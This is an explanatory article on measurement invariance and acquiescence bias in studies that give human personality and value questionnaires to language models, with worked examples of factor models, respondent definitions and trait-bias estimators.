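# Measurement invariance of value and personality questionnaires given to language models

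## What measurement invariance is and which comparisons depend on it

A questionnaire or test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group of respondents. Two people with the same level of the quality being measured then tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists rely on this property when they compare countries, sexes or age groups. Since about 2022, researchers have also given personality and value questionnaires to large language models and compared the scores between models, languages and prompts. Those comparisons depend on measurement invariance too.

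Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a questionnaire of 57 items. One item describes a person for whom looking after loved ones is important, and the respondent rates how well the description fits from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Suppose that one model averages 4.0 on such benevolence items in English and 4.8 on the same items in Turkish. Its answers may lean further towards caring for others in Turkish, or the Turkish word for "important" may be a little milder, so that the same leaning gets a higher rating. The two averages are equally consistent with both explanations. Researchers who study people have faced this problem for decades. For example, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, examined whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable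 at all.

Researchers began giving human questionnaires to models largely because the questionnaires already existed. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, describe this reuse as resource-efficient and attribute the interest in models' "extraversion" or "psychopathy" to how human-like their replies had become. Established questionnaires also come with human scores for comparison. Rozen and colleagues could compare their models with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They mention earlier studies that examined GPT-3's answers to a scale of human values at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and compared ChatGPT with the World Values Survey. Sühr and colleagues warn that such questionnaires usually need careful adaptation even when they are used with a different human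 population.

### Items, traits and the one-factor model

A questionnaire is meant to measure a construct, or latent trait, such as benevolence or extraversion. Researchers cannot observe the trait directly, so they infer it from answers to items. An item is one statement or question, usually with five or six answer options. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I am introverted" for extraversion, indicates less. Before averaging the answers, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed ones, which on a 5-point scale means subtracting each from 6.

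The simplest account of how a trait produces an answer is the one-factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The factor loading is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. An item with a loading near zero carries almost no information about the trait. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. Noise is everything else that affects the answer to an item, and it averages out to zero. Each item has its own intercept, loading and amount of noise.

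A latent trait has no natural scale, so the analyst chooses where to put zero. Many analysts put it at a group's average, which makes the intercept the answer expected from an average member of that group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept this way. The choice of zero changes the numbers but doesn't affect the argument, as long as the analyst uses one scale for all the groups.

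Most questionnaires cover several traits. Each item then has a loading on every trait, ideally high on the trait it was written for and near zero on the rest. The factor structure is the pattern of which items vary together and so appear to share a trait.

### Meredith's definition

The definition that work on language models still cites comes from the psychologist William Meredith's presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it over from earlier work by Mellenbergh and stated it for answers X, a trait W and a variable V that sorts respondents into groups:

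F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

F is a probability distribution over possible answers. The left side is the distribution for respondents who have trait level w and belong to group v; the right side ignores the group. If the two sides are equal, knowing a respondent's group does not improve a prediction of the answers once the trait level is known. Meredith proved that this is equivalent to answers and group being statistically independent at each level of the trait. The groups may still differ in the trait, and their average scores may differ widely, as long as every difference in scores comes through the trait. In the Turkish example, Turkish and English runs in which the model has the same level of benevolence must have the same distribution of answers to each item.

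Invariance failed in Meredith's own data. He had scores on 12 cognitive tests from 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old, and fitted a model with three underlying abilities and the same loadings for both sexes. The model fitted acceptably when he let some tests have a sex difference beyond what the abilities explained (chi-square 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom, p = .184, with equal noise variances for both sexes). Chi-square measures the mismatch between model and data, and a small p means that chance is a poor explanation for it. When he required the three abilities to explain every sex difference, chi-square rose to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom, with p = .002. One of the tests with a sex difference of its own measured general information, which Meredith attributed to the men's better education. If he was right, using that test to compare the men's and women's abilities would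 have mistaken a difference in education for a difference in ability.

The definition assumes a population in which it makes sense to measure the trait with these items, and whether language models are such a population is disputed. Sühr and colleagues argued in 2023 that giving a model a personality test assumes that the model has personality as psychologists define it for humans. The argument of Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, is easier to test. They liken the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. They grant that no one can prove that language models lack personality, but researchers can check whether the personality model behind the test explains the variation in a language model's answers as well as it explains the variation in people's. If it does not, either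 the test is flawed or the construct differs between the two groups, and the failure alone does not show which.

Invariance must also be checked separately for each grouping. Meredith points out that a test that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant once the analyst divides each sex by age. Similarly, evidence that a questionnaire works alike in English and Turkish under one prompt does not show that it does so under another.

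### Four levels, and what each one licenses

Equality of whole distributions is a demanding condition, so researchers usually approach it in steps. They fit the factor model to several groups at once, a method called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, and see how many parameters they can hold equal across the groups, adding a constraint at each step.

Configural invariance means that every group has the same factor structure, with the same number of traits and the same items attached to each. It lets a researcher compare structure, for example by reporting that the benevolence items form one factor in both languages. It does not justify comparing scores, because the loadings may still differ between groups. If configural invariance fails, the groups differ in what the items measure or in which items measure it. It often fails for language models because their answers do not show the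 factor structure found in humans.

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose a researcher uses a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person, to raise a model's benevolence by 2 units in both English and Turkish. The item has a loading of 0.5 in English, so the answer rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. In Turkish the loading is 0.25, so the answer rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The model appears half as responsive to the persona in Turkish, although the trait rose by the same amount in both languages. With equal loadings, the same change in the trait would produce the same change in the answer.

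Intercepts cancel when one answer from a group is subtracted from another from the same group. Metric invariance is therefore enough for comparing differences within groups, and for comparing how traits relate to each other or to outside variables. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, a 2016 paper, calls it necessary and sufficient for comparing correlations between factors across groups.

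Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only at this level do group averages become comparable. Let the loading be 0.5 in both languages and the model's benevolence be 4 in both. With an intercept of 2.0 in English and 2.8 in Turkish, the expected scores are

English: 2.0 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.0

Turkish: 2.8 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.8

The 0.8 gap from the opening case appears even though the trait is equal in both languages. The same intercepts can also hide a real difference. If benevolence were 4 in English and 2.4 in Turkish, the Turkish score would be 2.8 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 4.0, the same as the English score, and a researcher would report that language made no difference.

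When the loadings are equal, the difference between two group averages is the difference in intercepts plus the loading times the difference in the trait, and a researcher sees only the sum. When the loadings differ, the distortion depends on the level of the trait, so no fixed correction can remove it. For example, if two groups have the same trait level and an intercept of 2.0, but loadings of 0.5 and 0.25, their average scores are the same when the trait is 0, differ by 0.5 when it is 2, and differ by 1.0 when it is 4.

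Strict invariance adds the requirement that noise variances be equal across groups. Researchers disagree about whether comparisons need it. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat it as a necessary condition for comparing a construct between groups, while many studies stop at the scalar level. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a validation study with 456 Polish and 441 American participants, tested the first three levels and treated scalar invariance as sufficient for comparing means. The one-factor model suggests that claims about individual scores need strict invariance but claims about group means do not, because noise averages to zero and so unequal noise does not shift a mean. Meredith was concerned with selection for jobs and college places, where equally qualified people have different chances of being selected if one group's scores are noisier. The same problem affects a study that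 counts how many of a model's runs score above 5 on benevolence in each language, because more erratic answers in one language will change its count even if the trait is the same.

The one-factor model treats answers as points on a continuous scale, but questionnaires offer only five or six options. Analysts therefore replace the intercept with thresholds, the trait levels at which a respondent's answer changes from one option to the next, and require these to be equal across groups. If the threshold between "like me" and "very much like me" is lower in Turkish, more Turkish answers will be "very much like me" at the same level of benevolence.

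Many authors call the metric level "weak" and the scalar level "strong" invariance. Meredith used "strong" and "strict" for the factor model much as researchers do today, but he used "weak measurement invariance" differently, to mean that the groups have the same mean and variance of answers at each trait level, though the rest of the distribution may differ.

### Which comparisons of language models need it

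Whether a study needs measurement invariance depends on the claim it makes. According to Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, a study that describes one model has no groups to compare, so invariance does not apply, although the questionnaire must still give stable answers and show a sensible structure. A study that directly compares a model's score with a human score must first establish scalar invariance, or threshold invariance if the questionnaire uses ordered response categories. Lin calls configural and metric invariance necessary but insufficient for this comparison.

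Comparisons between models, model versions or prompts fall in between, and Lin's position on them is less clear. In one place Lin treats differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability, to be handled by checking whether rewording changes the score. In another, Lin says invariance "may need to be established" when researchers compare systematically varied prompts and interpret the differences as differences in the construct. The two statements are consistent if the need for invariance depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who reports that a score moves by half a point when the answer options change order is describing instability, and doesn't need to show that the two scores measure the same trait. That is needed to claim that a certain prompt makes the model more benevolent, because the claim compares trait levels.

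Agreement with human averages deserves particular suspicion, because a model can match them without the items measuring anything. Sühr and colleagues (2026) note that average Big Five scores in one human reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint of 3. A respondent that picks the same option every time also averages 3 if the questionnaire has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. For example, a constant answer of 4 is scored as 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed items.

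Passing an invariance test supports the claim that the items work alike in two groups, but it doesn't fully validate the questionnaire. Researchers need other evidence to establish whether the shared trait should be called "benevolence" and whether it predicts anything the model does outside the questionnaire.

### The questionnaires, and Schwartz's circle of values

Studies of language models use a few questionnaires developed for people. Most of the personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness to experience. The moral questionnaires are based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few separate concerns, such as care and loyalty.

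| Instrument | What it measures | Items | Keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP 50-item markers | Big Five | 50 | Forward and reverse |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | Big Five, with 30 narrower facets | 300 | Forward and reverse |
| BFI-2 | Big Five, with 15 facets | 60 | Half forward, half reverse |
| HEXACO-60 | Six traits: a variant of the Big Five plus honesty-humility | 60 | Forward and reverse |
| PVQ-21 | Schwartz's ten values | 21 | All forward |
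| PVQ-40 | Schwartz's ten values | 40 | All forward |
| PVQ-RR | Schwartz's refined 19 values | 57 | All forward |
| MFQ-30 | Five moral foundations | 30 | All forward |
| MFQ-2 | Six moral foundations | 36 | All forward |
| World Values Survey items | Attitudes to family, religion, politics, work and more | About 290 in the 2017–2022 wave; studies pick subsets | No common keying; answer formats vary |

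The last column matters more for language models than it usually does for people. If every item is forward-keyed, a respondent that agrees with everything scores high on every trait, and the habit can't be detected from the answers.

The three versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) are based on the theory of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values. He arranged them in a circle according to the motives behind them. In order, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (keeping to social expectations), tradition (respect for custom), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism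 (the welfare of all people and of nature). Conformity and tradition share one segment because they serve nearly the same motive.

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who prizes independence tends to prize novelty too and to care less about fitting in. Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other runs from self-enhancement (achievement and power) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism borders both openness to change and self-enhancement. A 2012 revision divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. Benevolence, for example, now has one part about caring for others and another about being dependable. The PVQ-RR measures each of the 19 values with three items.

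The theory makes two kinds of prediction that researchers can test on a model. The first is about the order of average scores. According to Rozen and colleagues, people in most societies rank care for those close to them high and dominance over others low, and researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries. The second is about correlations between scores. A respondent who gives power a high score should tend to give benevolence a low one. Value researchers study relative priorities, so before comparing scores they subtract each respondent's average over all items from each of that respondent's scores, which is called ipsative centring.

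Centring removes only some intercept differences. If the Turkish version raises every answer by 0.8, centring removes the whole shift. If it raises only the three benevolence-care items in the PVQ-RR, the overall average rises by 3 × 0.8 / 57, or about 0.04, so centring leaves nearly all of the false gap. This can also distort a comparison of rankings, since a gap of that size can move benevolence past several other values in the order.

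The predicted correlations, such as the one between power and benevolence, can be computed only across many respondents who differ from one another. A researcher who has one language model must therefore first decide what to count as a respondent.

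## Deciding what counts as one respondent

Factor analysis is used to find items whose answers rise and fall together across the rows of a table, which has one row per respondent and one column per item. In a survey of people, each row is a person. Researchers who study language models have mostly used one of four things as a row: a repeated run of one model, a run under a persona prompt, a run that starts from a planted answer, or a different model. A factor can only describe something that differs between rows, so the choice of row determines what the factors can describe.

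The answers to each item also have to vary across rows. The correlation between two items is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. An item with the same answer in every row has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other item is undefined. This is rare in samples of several hundred people but common with language models.

### Repeated runs of one model

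In the simplest design, researchers give one model the same questionnaire many times. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models, to match the 401 people they had recruited. They used the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. They drew a temperature between 0 and 1 for each run.

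GPT-4-Turbo's answers to a number of items on both questionnaires did not vary across all 401 runs, so Peereboom and colleagues could not run a factor analysis and had to drop the model. For example, it answered "not at all like me" to every item on sadistic cruelty in every run. Sühr and colleagues had the same difficulty with the BFI-2. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and most items showed no variance at each setting.

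When runs differ, the difference is sampling noise. For each item, a model assigns a probability to every answer option, and each run draws one option. If a researcher asks every item in a new conversation at a fixed temperature, the draws are independent, so a run that produces a 5 on one benevolence item is no more likely than any other run to produce a 5 on the next. The expected correlation between the items is therefore zero whatever the model's traits are, and even 10,000 runs would not reveal a factor.

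If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, as in the study by Peereboom and colleagues, its answers can be correlated because each one becomes part of the text that the model continues. A factor could reflect only this carry-over. Varying the temperature between runs can also create correlations. Suppose that a model always answers 5 to two unrelated items at a low temperature, and at a high temperature answers 5 or 3 with equal probability, independently for each item. If half of the runs use each setting, each item has a variance of 0.75 and the two items have a covariance of 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.33 that comes entirely from the temperature. Peereboom and colleagues checked for this by collecting another 401 responses per model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They still found no sensible factor structure, so their temperature sampling cannot be the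 only reason for the arbitrary factors they reported.

### Planted first answers

Sühr and colleagues also tried to create variation by seeding. They set the answer to the first BFI-2 item to one of the five options, and the model then answered the other 59 items in the same conversation. They collected 100 questionnaires this way without using personas.

Seeded rows differ in their opening answer and in what follows from it. A factor would describe how strongly the model keeps its later answers in line with earlier ones, which is a property of how it continues a text. Seeding also adds little variation. If a model is otherwise deterministic, five opening answers can produce at most five different completed questionnaires, however many the researcher collects. Even with seeding, Sühr and colleagues had to remove two items for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4 because the model answered them identically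 in every questionnaire.

### One model under many personas

Persona prompts produce much more variation, and some researchers use them for that reason. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) uses personas to maximise response variability. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues say their analysis needs variation from prompts. They built 1,250 response profiles for each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as a liking for remodelling homes, with different wordings of the instructions and answer options. Sühr and colleagues used 100 descriptions, including one of a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing.

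The respondents in this design are simulated people. A factor found among them would describe how the model portrays differences between people, such as whether it also plays talkative characters as energetic, rather than a trait of the model itself. Similarly, an actor who convincingly plays both shy and outgoing characters understands extraversion, but we can't tell from the performances how outgoing the actor is.

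In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared such simulated people with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 survey items about work. They asked 37 models to answer as people with the same profiles. Changing only a persona's job role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between the real groups. But the simulated people used less of the answer scale, with a standard deviation within one questionnaire of 0.79, against 1.19 for the employees. Their answers were also too consistent with each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences an outcome through another, that were absent in the human data, and found four of them in the simulated data. A persona sample can therefore contain relationships that are absent in the people it imitates, and a factor analysis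 of it may look cleaner than it should.

The researcher also decides how much the simulated people differ. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* drew most persona characteristics at random with equal probabilities, but weighted mental health to approximate the elevated symptom rates reported in Italy during the COVID-19 lockdown. A different weighting would have changed the spread of answers. If half of the personas are cheerful and half are gloomy, differences in cheerfulness will probably dominate the factors. A comparison between two models or two languages should therefore use the same personas for both.

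Serapio-García and colleagues built 1,250 profiles from 50 persona descriptions, an average of 25 per description. Profiles that share a description differ only in the wording around the items, so an analysis that treats all 1,250 as independent respondents will overstate its precision.

### Many models answering once

The remaining design treats each model as one respondent, as a survey treats each person. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used 56 models and set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. The rows of data then differ because companies trained the models differently, and a factor describes a dimension along which trained models differ.

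That dimension need not be the trait named in the questionnaire. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in their scores. The component was related in one direction to how readily a model endorsed statements about inner experience, and in the other to how socially desirable the statements were. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between their models to response bias, a tendency toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. Five of their 56 models gave the same answer to all 300 items of a personality questionnaire. Such a model can stay in the sample because the items still vary across the other models, but its answers contain no information about any trait.

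The main difficulty is the small number of models. Suppose that 56 models answer the 60 items of the BFI-2. Factor analysis uses each answer's deviation from the item's average. For each item, these deviations add up to zero across the models, so the last model's deviation can be worked out from the other 55. The 60 × 60 covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most 55, and its determinant is zero. The standard method of fitting a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), which tests a factor structure fixed beforehand, needs the logarithm of that determinant. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the standard method cannot fit an item-level CFA to these data.

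A very small sample can produce a factor by itself. Suppose one model answers three items with 4, 2 and 5 and another answers with 2, 3 and 1. The item averages are 3, 2.5 and 3, so the first model's deviations are 1, −0.5 and 2, and the second model's are −1, 0.5 and −2. These differ only in sign, so one component explains 100% of the variance, as it would for any two sets of answers that are not identical. Plisiecki and colleagues got this result for a questionnaire about coping with stress, which only two models had answered in full, and they point out that it does not establish a stable one-dimensional structure.

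Plisiecki and colleagues ran exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a structure without fixing one beforehand, only when the models with complete answers outnumbered the items. Only 39 models had complete answers to the 60 items of the BFI-2, so they used principal component analysis, as they did for 15 other questionnaires. Principal component analysis summarises variation and can run on fewer respondents than items, but it does not separate what the items share from the noise in each item. Even where they could use factor analysis, there were sometimes barely more models than items, such as 34 models for the 32 items of a moral foundations questionnaire.

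A researcher can reduce the number of variables instead. The BFI-2 has 12 items for each trait, so 56 models are enough to compute a CFA for one trait, although the estimates will be rough. However, a one-trait analysis cannot show whether the extraversion items also measure something else, such as agreeableness. Meyer and colleagues kept the number of variables small by comparing two averages per model for each trait, one over the forward-keyed items and one over the reverse-keyed items.

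Models are also related to each other. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes from one family as separate respondents, reasoning that each is a distinct trained system. Such models may still share training data and methods, so 56 models could carry less information than 56 unrelated people. Meyer and colleagues describe their sample as large by current standards but small for studying individual differences. But related models can score very differently. On the main component found by Plisiecki and colleagues, where models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

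### Checking that the items share anything

Before fitting factors, analysts check whether the answers are factorable, meaning that the items share enough variance for a factor to be possible. Peereboom and colleagues used the two common checks and required a pass on both. Bartlett's test asks whether all the correlations between items could be zero in the population, and a p-value below 0.05 rejects that possibility. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin index (KMO) estimates how much of the variance the items have in common, and should be above 0.6. It compares the ordinary correlations with the partial correlations, which are what remains between two items after removing everything they share with the others:

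KMO = sum of squared correlations / (sum of squared correlations + sum of squared partial correlations)

If three items all correlate at 0.5 with each other, each partial correlation is 0.33 and the KMO is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.11) = 0.69, which passes. If the correlations are only 0.2, the partial correlations are 0.17 and the KMO is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.028) = 0.59, which fails. In a sample of 401, Bartlett's test would still easily reject the hypothesis that the correlations are zero (chi-square of about 44 on 3 degrees of freedom), because a large sample makes even weak correlations detectable.

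Peereboom and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the Dark Side of Humanity Scale passed Bartlett's test but failed the KMO, so the researchers did not run a factor analysis on those answers. The human answers passed both checks. Both models also passed both checks on the HEXACO-60, but the factors that emerged were mostly arbitrary. A pass means only that answers to the items vary together, which could come from a trait, carry-over between answers or a varying temperature. Neither check works unless respondents outnumber items. Otherwise the correlation matrix has a determinant of zero, so the logarithm needed for Bartlett's test and the inverse needed for the KMO do not exist.

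### Is a model an individual or a population?

These designs reflect a dispute about what a language model resembles, which Peereboom and colleagues call a measurement unit problem. A model learns from text by many people and samples from what it has learned, so one could compare it to a population from which each run draws a member. One could also compare it to a single "average" person who answers slightly differently each time.

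The definition of a respondent matters because researchers cannot validate a questionnaire on a single individual. In the one-factor model, if the trait stays at 4, an item with an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5 has an expected answer of 4. So does an item with an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0, which does not measure the trait. Repeating the questionnaire cannot distinguish the two items, because only the noise changes. Researchers need respondents whose trait levels differ.

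Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model is like a population, and acknowledged that their factor analyses would not be possible if it is like an individual. They argued that even then the scores should correlate as theory predicts, with honesty-humility falling as dark traits rise. These correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57 in their human sample but were about +0.4 for GPT-3.5. Their argument is weak because traits can correlate differently across people than within one person over time. For example, skilled typists tend to be faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

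Sühr and colleagues treated each model as an individual when measuring its tendency to agree, and as a population in their factor analyses. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as an individual in its default state because most users encounter that behaviour, though they consider it an open question what a "model individual" is. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) proposes treating language models together as a distinct behavioural population. On this view, questionnaire scores are controlled measurements of behaviour, useful for comparing models and conditions even if the human meaning of the trait does not carry over. This avoids the validation problem only if researchers do not call the scores "extraversion" or "benevolence".

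Treating each model as an individual makes sense only if models differ from each other in stable ways. Peereboom and colleagues suggested comparing the variation between responses with the variation within them. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did something similar with word ratings. Ten models each rated more than 100,000 words five times on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral a word is. The researchers split each rating into parts:

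rating = overall average + consensus on the word + model's general lean + model's own view of the word + noise

Nothing else changes between the five repetitions, so differences among them are noise. The "model's own view" is the part of a model's rating of a word that stays consistent across repetitions after removing the consensus and the model's habit of rating everything high or low. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that models differ in stable ways, at least under one prompt. It does not show that human questionnaires capture these differences, and Kriegmair and Wulff chose word ratings partly because they doubt that such questionnaires are valid for models.

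There is little evidence for treating plain repeated runs as a population, since no human population would give identical answers to a whole set of items 401 times. For the other designs, a researcher can decide what counts as one respondent by stating which differences the study is about and choosing respondents that differ in those ways.

| Question | One respondent | What differs between respondents | What a factor would describe | Main weakness |
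|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one model answer consistently? | One run of the same prompt | Sampling noise | No trait; report the spread of answers instead | Answers are often identical |
| Do earlier answers shape later ones? | One run after a planted first answer | The opening answer and its effects | Carry-over within a conversation | Few distinct starting points |
| How does one model portray differences between people? | One persona | The descriptions and the model's portrayal of them | How traits go together in the simulated people | The researcher sets the spread, and the answers are too consistent |
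| On what dimensions do trained models differ? | One model in its default state | Training | A dimension that separates models, which may be response bias | Few models, some of them related |
| How much of the difference between models is stable? | One model, with several runs each | Training, with noise estimated separately | No factor; the result is a share of variance | Covers only the prompts used |

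## Detecting acquiescence with reverse-keyed items

A respondent's answers should depend on the content of the items, however the researcher defines a respondent. Some respondents instead agree with almost any statement, which is called acquiescence. Acquiescence is one kind of response bias, and other kinds favour disagreement or one labelled option. In the one-factor model, a response bias acts like a shift in the intercept of every item. Two language models with the same extraversion but different biases will give different answers to the same items, so comparing their averages leads to the same error as comparing averages across two languages without scalar invariance.

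Reverse-keyed items reveal acquiescence, the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. An outgoing respondent agrees with "I am extraverted" and disagrees with "I am introverted", while an acquiescent respondent agrees with both. Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed with both.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe an answer with this model:

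answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a 5-point scale. The key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is in the same units as the answers, so an unbiased respondent with a trait of 4 answers 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed items, apart from noise. The bias is the amount added to the respondent's answer on every item, and it can be negative.

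Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. For one respondent and one trait, this leaves two equations:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

The reverse mean here is the average of the raw answers, before the scorer flips them. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. Solving for each gives the two estimators:

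trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, all rated from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, and its acquiescence bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model 4.2 and call it outgoing, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip the 3.8 to 2.2 and call it withdrawn. If the scale has equal numbers of both kinds of item, the usual score is the average of 4.2 and 2.2, which is 3.2, and the bias cancels.

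A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, such as any version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, provides only the first equation. A forward mean of 4.2 could come from a trait of 4.2 with no bias, a trait of 3.2 with a bias of 1.0, or any other pair that adds up to 4.2. Adding more forward-keyed items does not separate trait from bias.

The estimators can mislead even when a questionnaire has both forward- and reverse-keyed items. A model that gives the same answer to every item always gets a trait estimate of 3. If that answer is 4, the bias estimate of 1 reveals the pattern, but if it is 3, the bias estimate is 0 and the pattern goes undetected.

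The ends of the scale also distort the estimates. With a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1.0, the model equation predicts a forward mean of 5.5 and a reverse mean of 2.5. But the highest possible answer is 5, so the forward mean can't exceed 5. With a forward mean of 5, the estimated bias is 0.75 and the estimated trait is 4.25.

Finally, the equation assumes that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally easy to agree with. But few people admit to insulting others, for example, even if they are disagreeable. If this makes answers to a scale's reverse-keyed items 0.5 lower than the equation predicts, the estimated bias will be 0.25 too low and the estimated trait 0.25 too high. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out such differences between items, along with preferences for the middle or the extremes of the scale. They also gave the same items to people, which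 provides a baseline for judging a model's results.

### The agree-bias measure

Sühr and colleagues had already measured the same quantity in a slightly different form. They first flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items. They then subtracted the average flipped score on those items from the average score on the forward-keyed items, and called the difference "agree bias":

agree bias = forward mean − (6 − reverse mean) = forward mean + reverse mean − 6

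The agree bias is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation. In the example above, the agree bias is 4.2 − 2.2 = 2.0, and the bias in their equation is 1.0. A respondent that always answers 5 has the largest possible agree bias, which is 4.

The two measures match exactly only if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cover the same mix of traits. Suppose a questionnaire measures one trait with 8 forward-keyed and 2 reverse-keyed items, and another with 2 forward-keyed and 8 reverse-keyed items. A respondent with trait levels of 4 and 2 and no bias would average (8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6 on the forward-keyed items and (2 × 4 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.4 on the flipped reverse-keyed items. The calculated agree bias is therefore 1.2, although the respondent has none. Sühr and colleagues averaged over all five traits, so their figures could contain some error of this kind. Calculating the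 bias for each trait separately avoids it.

One study gave the 50-item IPIP markers to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had answered the same items online. The average agree bias was close to zero in people, 0.6 in GPT-4, and 1.5 in both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This corresponds to a bias of about 0.3 points per answer for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

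To test whether these values were unusual, Sühr and colleagues checked how many people had an agree bias at least as large as each model's. The share was below 0.5% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It was about 11% for GPT-4, whose difference from people was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of an unusual agree bias in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but only suggestive for GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues also recorded a 3 whenever a model's reply was not one of the answer options, which would pull the agree bias towards zero if it happened often.

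### How much of the difference between models is bias

A single model's bias measures how far its answers are off. Comparing many models also requires knowing whether the differences between them come from the trait or from the bias. To find out, Meyer and colleagues correlate the forward mean with the reverse mean across respondents.

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is −1. If they differ only in bias, the two means rise and fall together, and the correlation is +1. When both vary independently, each mean has a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance, and the covariance between them is the bias variance minus the trait variance. The correlation ρ is therefore

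ρ = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

and rearranging gives the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = bias variance / (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The four invented models below have traits 0.3 above or below the midpoint, and biases of 0.6 in either direction.

| Model | Trait | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
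|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | +0.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.7 | +0.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| C | 3.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| D | 2.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The trait variance is 0.09 and the bias variance is 0.36, so ρ is 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.6 and the bias share is 80%. Ranking these models by their forward means would put B above C, although C has the higher trait value.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, in which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. The 56 models they tested answered each item in a new conversation, and the human data came from 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The bias share was therefore 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. The questionnaire mostly separates people by trait, but it mostly separates models by whether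 they lean towards the top or bottom of the scale.

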